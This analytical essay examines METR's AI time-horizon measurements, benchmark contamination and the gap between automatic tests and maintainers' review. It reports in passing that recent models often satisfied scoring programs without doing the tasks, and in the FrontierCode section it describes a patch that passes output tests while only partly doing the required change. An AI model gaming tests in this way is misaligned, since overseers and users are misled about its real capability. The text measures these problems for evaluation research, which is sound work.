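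The shortage of long tasks matters less for these six models. Only three of the 500 problems are in the band above four hours, and Kwa and colleagues found that they did not meaningfully affect the results. The trend is less well supported at its lower end, because the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, around a minute each, are extrapolated below the 3.9 minutes assigned to the shortest tasks. The other horizons run from 6 to 51 minutes, mostly within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks. If these problems also have a flat stretch, it could account for some of the fast growth.

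Correcting for the time bands raises Claude 3 Opus's horizon to about 18 minutes and o1's to about 93, and leaves all six models with horizons two to four times longer than on METR's tasks. One possible reason is that the projects are public and popular, so models may have read the code, the discussion of each issue and the fix itself during training. This exposure would lengthen every model's horizon, but it would speed up the trend only if newer models had more of it.

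### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

The best evidence of exposure comes from OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

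At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. In one case, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, sometimes because the original fix had dealt with several issues and the problem described only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

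About 82 of the full 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% leaves almost no room for measuring further progress. But models do solve some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it referred to the release notes of a later version of Django, which describe the parameter that the tests required.

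OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the developers' original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the task's identification number alone.

This is strong evidence that later scores are unreliable. It bears less directly on the 70-day doubling time, because OpenAI tested models released about a year or more after the six that Kwa and colleagues used. Project maintainers would also reject much of the work that passes the tests, so faulty tests are only one of the scoring problems. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it found that exposure was rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

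### Other coding benchmarks with human times

In 2025, METR compared subject areas by applying its method to nine existing benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Nobody had timed people on those problems, so METR's Thomas Kwa used his own typical times from practising for job interviews: 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. Software, mathematics and science benchmarks all gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in 2025, doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of that range.

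LiveCodeBench also shows how much these results depend on the human times. Success there fell far more steeply with human time than on METR's tasks. The two slopes would match only if hard problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times, and METR thought that unlikely. It thought the slope was steeper because hard contest problems are harder in ways other than length. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR had to assume a typical steepness of 0.6. When it made the same assumption for LiveCodeBench, the estimate of o4-mini's horizon was much too long and growth looked too fast. METR also considered using the fee in place of human time on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, but o1's success was not significantly related to the fee.

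*WeirdML* is a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Its developer could not afford to time people on them, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need. GPT-4's horizon is 24 minutes (with an interval from 4 to 51 minutes) and GPT-5's is 14.5 hours, which gives a doubling time of about 5.0 months. This is very close to the 4.9 months between the GPT-4 and GPT-5 results on METR's revised suite, but the horizons on WeirdML are four to seven times longer than METR's.

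The source of the human times may explain that difference. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested how well two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, estimate human times from task descriptions. On Cybench, a set of hacking contests with recorded human times, both models ranked the tasks by difficulty roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. A constant overestimate would explain the long WeirdML horizons without changing the doubling time.

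BRIDGE itself takes a different approach and infers human times from the models' results. It uses item-response theory, like Nguyen and Fithian, on the results of many models across METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Besides its difficulty score, each task gets a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

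log(p / (1 − p)) = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

Liu and colleagues then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, for which they had human times. Each unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time (R² = 0.81). The line converts the difficulty of any other task into minutes. A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so the line also converts the model's ability into a time horizon.

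The horizons doubled about every six months, and those of the best models reached roughly two hours. Liu and colleagues call this independent validation of METR's result, but it is only partly independent, because METR's tasks set the conversion from difficulty to time. An error in METR's human times would therefore carry over. For most of the other tasks, BRIDGE infers the human time from the models' failures. If models were unusually bad at one benchmark, BRIDGE would estimate long human times for its tasks. It can therefore provide evidence of exponential growth and, to some extent, its rate, but it can't independently confirm the horizons.

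The comparisons with outside human times are more informative. On Cybench, 92.3% of the inferred times were within a factor of two of the time the first human team took to solve the task, though the correlation was moderate (R² = 0.45) and the test left out tasks that no model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times followed the annotators' bands in order and scale. That is surprising, since METR's contractors took far longer on short tasks than the bands imply. Both could be true if models find these problems easier than other problems that take humans as long, which would also explain why the horizons remain long after correcting the bands. The problems might be easier because the models saw the projects in training.

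### MirrorCode

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench take minutes to a few hours. Those in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, released in June 2026, are much longer. The agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet, but it can run the original freely, read the documentation and use some example tests. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. METR funded the work and helped to develop the benchmark, so it is not fully independent of METR. METR also wrote harder tasks of its own, which Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

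Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every one. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers. The original program is also absent during scoring, so an agent's solution can't call it.

At release, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none fully solved a large one. According to the release, as quoted in Clark's (2026) AI research newsletter *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and leading models from a year earlier scored about 30%.

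The most cited result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which still counts as a failure under the strict rule.

Epoch AI gives no time horizon for MirrorCode, and one would be hard to calculate because estimates like the one for gotree are so wide. At 40 hours a week, that estimate is 80 to 680 hours, which spans 3.1 doublings, or nine to thirteen months of progress at the doubling times METR measured on its revised suite for models since 2023 and since 2024. Even 80 hours is far more than the 30 hours of the longest task in that suite, so the result fits Cotra's view that agents can do much longer projects when the specification is exact.

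Epoch AI and one of its readers disagree about whether a rebuilt program is one long task or many short ones. The reader, commenting on *The Epoch Brief* (2026), argued that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall structure, each small enough for a model to write separately. Gotree, which has more than 40 commands, lends this objection some support. Epoch AI replied that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program because it has no source code to translate piece by piece. Both points can be right, and they matter for time horizons because METR admits only tasks that form one coherent piece of work.

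Models have probably also seen the source code of these open-source programs in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others despite signs that they had memorised them. It concluded that memorisation does not dominate the results, but could not rule out that it helps.

The regular leaderboard drops the original study's small programs, uses two programming languages per program instead of up to six, and allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The original study had no time limit, and one attempt ran for 19 days. Dropping programs that every model can rebuild lowers a model's score without any change in its ability, and Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

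### Whether progress has accelerated on other measures

METR's revised suite showed faster growth in recent years, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether other measures did too. The analysis used METR's revised horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. For each, it fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the error in predicting later models' results, then added one more data point and repeated these steps. This method favours curves that forecast well over curves that only fit past data closely.

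Progress on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fit each of the three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time. Horizons therefore grew exponentially within each group of models, but a single doubling time for both groups fits badly. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

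The agreement supports METR's finding of faster growth, because the mathematics index uses none of METR's tasks. Epoch AI cautioned that all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have deliberately trained their models and a program can easily check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML complicates that explanation, because a program scores its tasks too, yet progress there was steady. Its published horizons also grew steadily, doubling about every 5.3 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and every 4.8 months from then to GPT-5. Epoch AI suggests that the set-up explains the difference, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If so, faster growth depends on whether a benchmark resembles the conditions companies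 train for, as well as on whether a program can score it. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

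## Automatic tests compared with human review of the same work

METR's suites, and almost all the benchmarks compared with them, use a program to decide whether an agent succeeded. This excludes tasks whose success a program can't detect. It also passes some work that people would reject, because tests check what code does and mostly don't check whether anyone else could maintain it. Researchers can measure how much poor work passes by asking people to review it. The excluded tasks are harder to study because there are no attempts to review, so the evidence about them is mostly an argument about how companies train their models.

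### Eighteen open-source issues

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with holistic review, in which a person judges whether the work is usable as it stands. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had resolved these issues in an earlier METR trial, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Each issue took them between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

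METR chose issues for which the developers had written tests, and an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing those tests. It passed them in 38% of attempts (±19 points). This is close to the success rate of about 43% expected from an agent with a 56-minute horizon and a typical steepness (b = 0.6) on tasks that take people 78 minutes.

METR staff then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt on each of 15 issues. They asked whether the project could merge the change into its code without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

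| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for the one in the first row, the problems were about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed. One task, for example, was to write a function that cuts a string without splitting emoji or other characters made of several parts. Its 26 tests check what the function returns, so a function with no documentation could pass them all.

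METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole issue. This suggests that the agent had done about two-thirds of the work, although such attempts counted as full successes under the tests and as failures under holistic review.

Four passing attempts are too few to show how often people would reject work that passes the tests. Even if reviewers accepted half of passing work, they would reject all four attempts about 6% of the time. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and they did not review human-written changes for comparison. Both projects have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic scaffold, which more development might have improved.

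### Maintainers' review of SWE-bench patches

METR (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses in a March study of SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes, that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Two maintainers came from the machine learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The original fixes for these problems changed about 17 lines on average, while those in the 2025 comparison changed over 500.

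The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. In the main analysis, they reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. They would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. This correction reduced the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' merge rate from 35 to 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 on the corrected figure. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

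The correction is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A raw merge rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the 68% and make the agents look worse than they should.

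Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 produced only slightly more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone, whereas the older model had often failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may come from that person's standards.

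Some good work also fails tests because, as OpenAI notes, developers write them to check one specific change. Accounting for this work would narrow the gap METR found between test results and maintainers' decisions, because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed. When METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one issue. However, METR hadn't chosen these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had found faulty tests in many of the problems that o3 struggled with.

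METR does not conclude that agents cannot write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review, and better prompting might fix many of the style problems.

### From merge rates to horizons

Human review can shorten a horizon by much more than the drop in success rates suggests. Suppose that an agent passes the tests with probability p(t) on tasks of length t, and that reviewers accept a constant share s of the work that passes. The success rate is then s × p(t), which reaches 50% where p(t) = 0.5/s. For an agent with a two-hour horizon on the tests and b = 0.6, the results are:

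| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | Horizon under review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 120 minutes |
| 90% | 93 minutes |
| 75% | 54 minutes |
| 60% | 19 minutes |
| 50% | none |

If reviewers reject half of the work that passes automatic tests, the agent cannot get above a 50% success rate even on trivial tasks, so it has no 50% time horizon. In practice, reviewers may accept a larger share of the work on short tasks, but any horizon measured when the acceptance rate is close to half is very unstable.

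METR calculated horizons from the same patches, using the human times in SWE-bench Verified's annotation bands:

| Model | Horizon on the tests | Horizon under maintainer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

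METR estimates that automatic tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold. That figure is probably too high, partly because the fits appear to use the maintainers' raw decisions, without correcting for the human-written patches that maintainers also reject. If a 34% approval rate under raw review counts as 50% after that correction, and the fitted curve's slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, the model's horizon under review rises from 8 minutes to about 17.

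METR's timed attempts at six of the problems showed that the annotators' times are also much too short for small fixes. The measured times change the 8-minute and 50-minute horizons to roughly 44 and 92 minutes, a twofold gap. With both adjustments, the gap is only about 1.5-fold. These adjustments rest on little evidence, so the size of the overstatement is much less certain than its direction. The 24-point gap in success rates doesn't depend on human times, so it is more reliable.

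The effect on growth is even less clear. If reviewers accept the same share of every model's passing work, and the curves of success against task length are equally steep, all the horizons shrink by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5. A constant share would produce nearly the same gap, so this finding doesn't show that tests overstate the growth in horizons. The models' pass rate on these problems rose from about a third to two-thirds in 15 months, or 27 points a year. If maintainers always accepted 57% of passing work, about the average after the correction, the merge rate would rise about 12 points a year more slowly than the pass rate.

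The slowdown also depends on which results METR includes. It falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR uses only models that led at release. On scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate. The interval for the difference in horizon doubling times runs from 158 months in one direction to 2 months in the other, and METR draws no conclusion from it.

### FrontierCode

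Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into criteria that a computer can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers listed the criteria for each change, including blockers, which a change must meet for them to merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability.

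Programs check whatever they can. For example, they run the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where good tests should fail. A language model grades style and readability, and adapts the reference tests when a correct solution uses different names. This deals with the overly strict tests that OpenAI complained about. Each task's author must look for loopholes by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, and then try to find a correct solution that fails.

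In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, so a test of the output would have passed. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its text, the first line of a warning would go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code could be merged.

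Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also has more tasks where the agent must infer unstated requirements, such as fixing the same bug in a second place.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
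| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28. The criteria became stricter and the tasks larger at the same time, so the scores can't show which change hurt the weaker models more. The scores also can't be converted into time horizons, because that would require human completion times and a pass or fail result for each attempt.

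In FrontierCode, maintainers write the grading criteria, but programs and a language model apply them, and no maintainer reads the agents' patches. This makes the results more consistent than human review, but the grading can miss flaws that the maintainers did not foresee. The scores also need a human baseline, because even very good work might score well below 100%. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of patches that their own projects had merged.

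### Training on what a program can score

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt at a task, so a program that gives one in seconds is far more practical than a reviewer who takes half an hour. METR's requirements for its tasks, such as clear instructions and a scoring program, are also features of good training exercises, so horizons on its suite may grow faster than ability on other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

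In April 2025, soon after the release of o3, a METR researcher predicted in a forum comment that horizons would double every 3 to 4 months on well-defined tasks that companies can train on, including most tasks with automatic scoring, while ability on more realistic tasks would keep to the long-term pace of 7 months. The researcher had noticed a growing gap between models' performance on well-defined tasks and their usefulness on METR's own code. Recent models also often satisfied a scoring program without doing the task, which suggested that they were learning habits in training that don't help with real work. The researcher expected the pattern to end eventually, because companies would learn to train on realistic tasks or because the returns to reinforcement learning would diminish. *METR Time Horizons* similarly forecast in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next, once reinforcement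 learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

The first half of the 2025 prediction has held up. On METR's revised suite, the horizon rose from two hours for o3 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.9 months. The second half is hard to test because nobody has a comparable series of horizons for realistic work.

METR's maintainer study comes closest, and its first and last models fit the prediction very well, though probably by luck. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 4 months on the tests and every 8 months under review. But GPT-5 came out less than two months before Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its horizon under review was 2 minutes, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so a series ending with GPT-5 would show no growth under review.

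To settle whether horizons based on automatic scoring and human review grow at different rates, someone would have to score the same work both ways for successive models. The tasks would need to range from minutes to days, with measured human times, and reviewers would also have to judge human work at each length. If one horizon doubled every 3.5 months and the other every 7, the ratio between them would double every 7 months and grow about elevenfold in two years. A change that large should be visible even if single horizons are off by a factor of two. If the ratio stayed roughly constant, automatic scoring would exaggerate what agents can do but measure their progress correctly.

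Some signs suggest that the gap between automatic tests and human review need not widen. In its 2025 comparison, METR noted that agents were making partial progress on documentation and code quality, which could be improving at a similar pace from a lower level. METR also suggested that the gap would be less of a barrier if language models could judge such work well enough to provide the training signal.

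Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 produced SWE-2 and raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 44.2% to 50.0%. This gain of 5.8 points is similar to the gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points on the other coding benchmarks in the announcement. On FrontierCode 2.0, released after SWE-2, the gain was 6.2 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve the qualities that FrontierCode rewards, at least when a computer can grade them. The results are weaker evidence about work that only a person can judge. Cognition also built both the model and the benchmark, so its training may have favoured the qualities the benchmark rewards.

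### Why METR still scores with programs

METR acknowledges on its time horizons page that agents do substantially worse under holistic review. It still uses automatic tests, mostly for practical reasons, because they are reusable, run quickly and need no reviewer. Reviewing one model's attempts on the revised suite, at half an hour each, would take about 17 weeks of full-time work. A METR researcher wrote in January that every benchmark has to trade realism and variety against the cost of building and running the tasks.

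Automatic tests also apply the same rule to a model from 2023 and a model from 2026, which matters for a trend that spans years. METR expects that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code. A trend based on human review could then rise or fall because the standards changed.

METR also says that it makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both humans and agents. It times contractors who have never seen the task, so they start with about as much background as the agent. A maintainer's standards depend partly on conventions that an outsider would take weeks to learn, so many of the contractors' solutions would probably fail a maintainer's review too. Switching to holistic review would mean timing people again, because work that a maintainer would accept takes longer than work that passes the tests. Human judgement is more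 practical for a small number of tasks, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported results on some tasks that don't give quick feedback.

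## The longer and harder-to-score tasks added in November 2026

By June 2026, METR's tasks could no longer show how capable the strongest models were. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and METR thought it probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said that setting an upper limit by testing alone would require more hard, ready-to-use tasks.

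On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results from TH2, a longer and harder set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Most of METR's tasks are still software work. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

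### How 27 hours compares with earlier results

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. That is nearly twice the pace in the 2025 paper (207 days) and a little faster than the revised suite's trend since 2023 (131 days), but slower than its trend since 2024 (89 days). The new figure supports the finding that growth sped up after 2023, but is not evidence that it sped up further in 2026. It is also within the 3 to 4 months that a METR researcher predicted in April 2025 for well-defined tasks.

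A doubling time of 3.6 months fits the earlier measurements fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on the revised suite. Going from one hour to 27 takes log2(27) = 4.75 doublings, or 17 months at this pace, so a trend line starting from that model reaches 27 hours in late July 2026. If the 27-hour model came out as late as November, the average doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 4.4 months.

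The same line predicts a horizon of about 9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in early February 2026. METR's published figure is 12 hours, and several of the alternative analyses in its March note gave 7 to 8 hours. If the 12-hour figure is right, the best horizon has only slightly more than doubled since then, which implies a doubling time of 5 to 8 months, depending on when the 27-hour model came out. Growth may have slowed in 2026, the 12-hour figure may have been too high, or the TH2 tasks may be harder for AI than older tasks that take people equally long. METR's March analyses already suggested that the 12-hour figure was too high, but they don't rule out the other explanations.

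The result is also lower than some forecasts based on the old suite. It is much closer to Cotra's abandoned forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 than to the later guess of over 100 hours. The comparison is inconclusive because Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models and used harder tasks than those Cotra considered.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a similar figure of 26.7 hours for the best horizon on 1 September, reconstructed by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. This does not confirm METR's result. Naam cites the figure to argue that such extrapolations are far too high, and it appears in a comparison of horizons at 80% success. On METR's first suite, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By that ratio, a model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a 50% horizon of roughly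 110 to 160 hours, several times what METR measured.

### What a single trend assumes

Horizons from two suites belong on one trend line only if an hour of human time means the same in both. It might not, because the TH2 tasks could be harder or easier for AI than older tasks of the same length, or the human times could be too long or too short in one suite. Either problem would affect the trend in the same way, by multiplying the horizons measured on the new tasks by some factor.

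Suppose METR measured the older models on the old tasks and the newest model only on TH2. The table shows how the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon changes if the 27-hour result corresponds to a different horizon on the old tasks. All rows use the same 17 months.

| TH2 tasks, compared with old tasks of the same length | Horizon on the old scale | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as old tasks half as long | 13.5 hours | 4.6 months |
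| Equally hard | 27 hours | 3.6 months |
| As hard as old tasks twice as long | 54 hours | 3.0 months |
| As hard as old tasks four times as long | 108 hours | 2.5 months |

The last row would reconcile METR's measurement with Cotra's guess and with the low end of the extrapolation that Naam cites. A factor of four is large but not absurd, since horizons on different subjects can differ by much more, and METR's estimates of human times are often wrong by a factor of two or more. An error in the other direction is just as possible. Tightly specified projects, such as rebuilding a program that the agent can run, seem easier for agents than other work that takes people as long, so a suite with many of them would lengthen measured horizons.

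The trend since 2019 is much less sensitive to an error in the last horizon. Horizons grew from GPT-2's 2.4 seconds to 27 hours in about seven and a half years, which is 15.3 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If the last horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would change only to 5.5 or 6.3 months. But the recent trend matters more for forecasting the next year or two, and it depends heavily on how the two suites fit together.

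The best check is to run the same models on both suites, but few models are useful for this. With a typical steepness (b = 0.6), GPT-4 would succeed on about one in 300 attempts at a 40-hour task, so its failures provide almost no information about the relative difficulty of such tasks. GPT-5 would succeed on about one in nine. A model with a 27-hour horizon would pass about 98% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, so its results there provide little information about the old suite. Most of the models that connect the two suites were released from late 2025 onwards and have horizons of several hours.

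Any peculiarity of these models then affects the connection. Opus 4.6, for example, is unusually good at optimisation. If it were the main link, new optimisation tasks would look easier, and other new tasks harder, than if the main link were a model with different strengths.

The relationship between human time and difficulty could also bend among the longer tasks, as it does in the older suite between 2 and 30 minutes. In October, Nguyen and Fithian recommended reading METR's horizons alongside plots of difficulty for AI against human time, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include diagnostics of their horizon estimates, but a plot shows the shape of this relationship well only where there are enough tasks.

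### Agents that do as well as the people they are compared with

Models usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This is compatible with the finite horizon of 27 hours, because a time horizon depends on whether an agent succeeds at a task that took somebody a certain time, while a direct comparison depends on who does better on the same problem. A model can do better than people even if it fails a fair share of its attempts, provided people fail too, as they often did on the longer tasks in METR's first suite.

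Horizons are particularly hard to define for optimisation tasks, where the pass mark is the average score people reach in a fixed time. People's scores tend to improve more slowly the longer they work, so at longer times a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in human time.

Suppose that people make a program run 2 times as fast after 8 hours of work, 2.2 times after 16 hours and 2.3 times after 32 hours. An agent that reaches 2.2 has matched 16 hours of human work, and one that reaches 2.3 has matched 32. A difference of less than 5% in the program's speed doubles the human time, and so would a 5% error in the human average. Errors of that size would be common if each average came from only a few people.

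If an agent beats everyone, its result gives only a lower limit on its time horizon. METR could have people work for longer to find out how much time they need to match the agent's score, but they might never reach it. In that case, the agent's advantage might come from something other than persistence, such as knowing more published techniques or running more experiments. Human time is a natural measure for an agent that does what people do but gets less far, and is less informative when people cannot match the agent in any practical amount of time.

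### A higher ceiling

The new tasks raised the upper limit on the time horizons METR can measure. Without them, the revised suite's results were unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not have measured a horizon of 27 hours well. Longer tasks make it possible to see failures beyond that range. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, however, each doubling of task length gives METR only 3.6 months before agents catch up again.

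The human time needed to keep tasks ahead of the best agents grows as fast as the agents' horizons, because the time needed for a human baseline is proportional to the length of the task. Timing people on fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, the same number of tasks, equally far ahead of the best agents, would take 32,000 hours, or 16 person-years. One person working 40 hours a week would need eight weeks to complete each 320-hour task, and at that rate the best horizon would grow by about 40% in the meantime.

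Cost can also bias which tasks get into a suite. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks. If a limited budget steered designers towards cheap tasks, agents would therefore look better than they are across the wider population of tasks, and this bias would probably increase with task length.

METR has also relied on evidence other than its own tasks. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks AI research capabilities. METR supplemented this with a few tasks of its own, run during ten business days of access to the model. This kind of assessment doesn't run out of tasks as a suite does, but it is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before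 METR signed it off.

### Tasks without clear, fast feedback

Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that depend on judgement, because they bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a design might be coherent and possible to run but measure something that METR already knows or doesn't need to know.

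Progress of this kind can't be turned into a doubling time because the labels rank designs without measuring how far apart they are. A move from one label to the next within a year is compatible with almost any rate of growth. To calculate a horizon, METR would need evaluation designs that take people anywhere from hours to weeks to produce, and a pass or fail judgement on each attempt. Reviewers would also have to judge human designs without knowing who wrote them. Otherwise, a strict reviewer's low marks could easily be mistaken for evidence of a weak model, as with maintainers' reviews of code.

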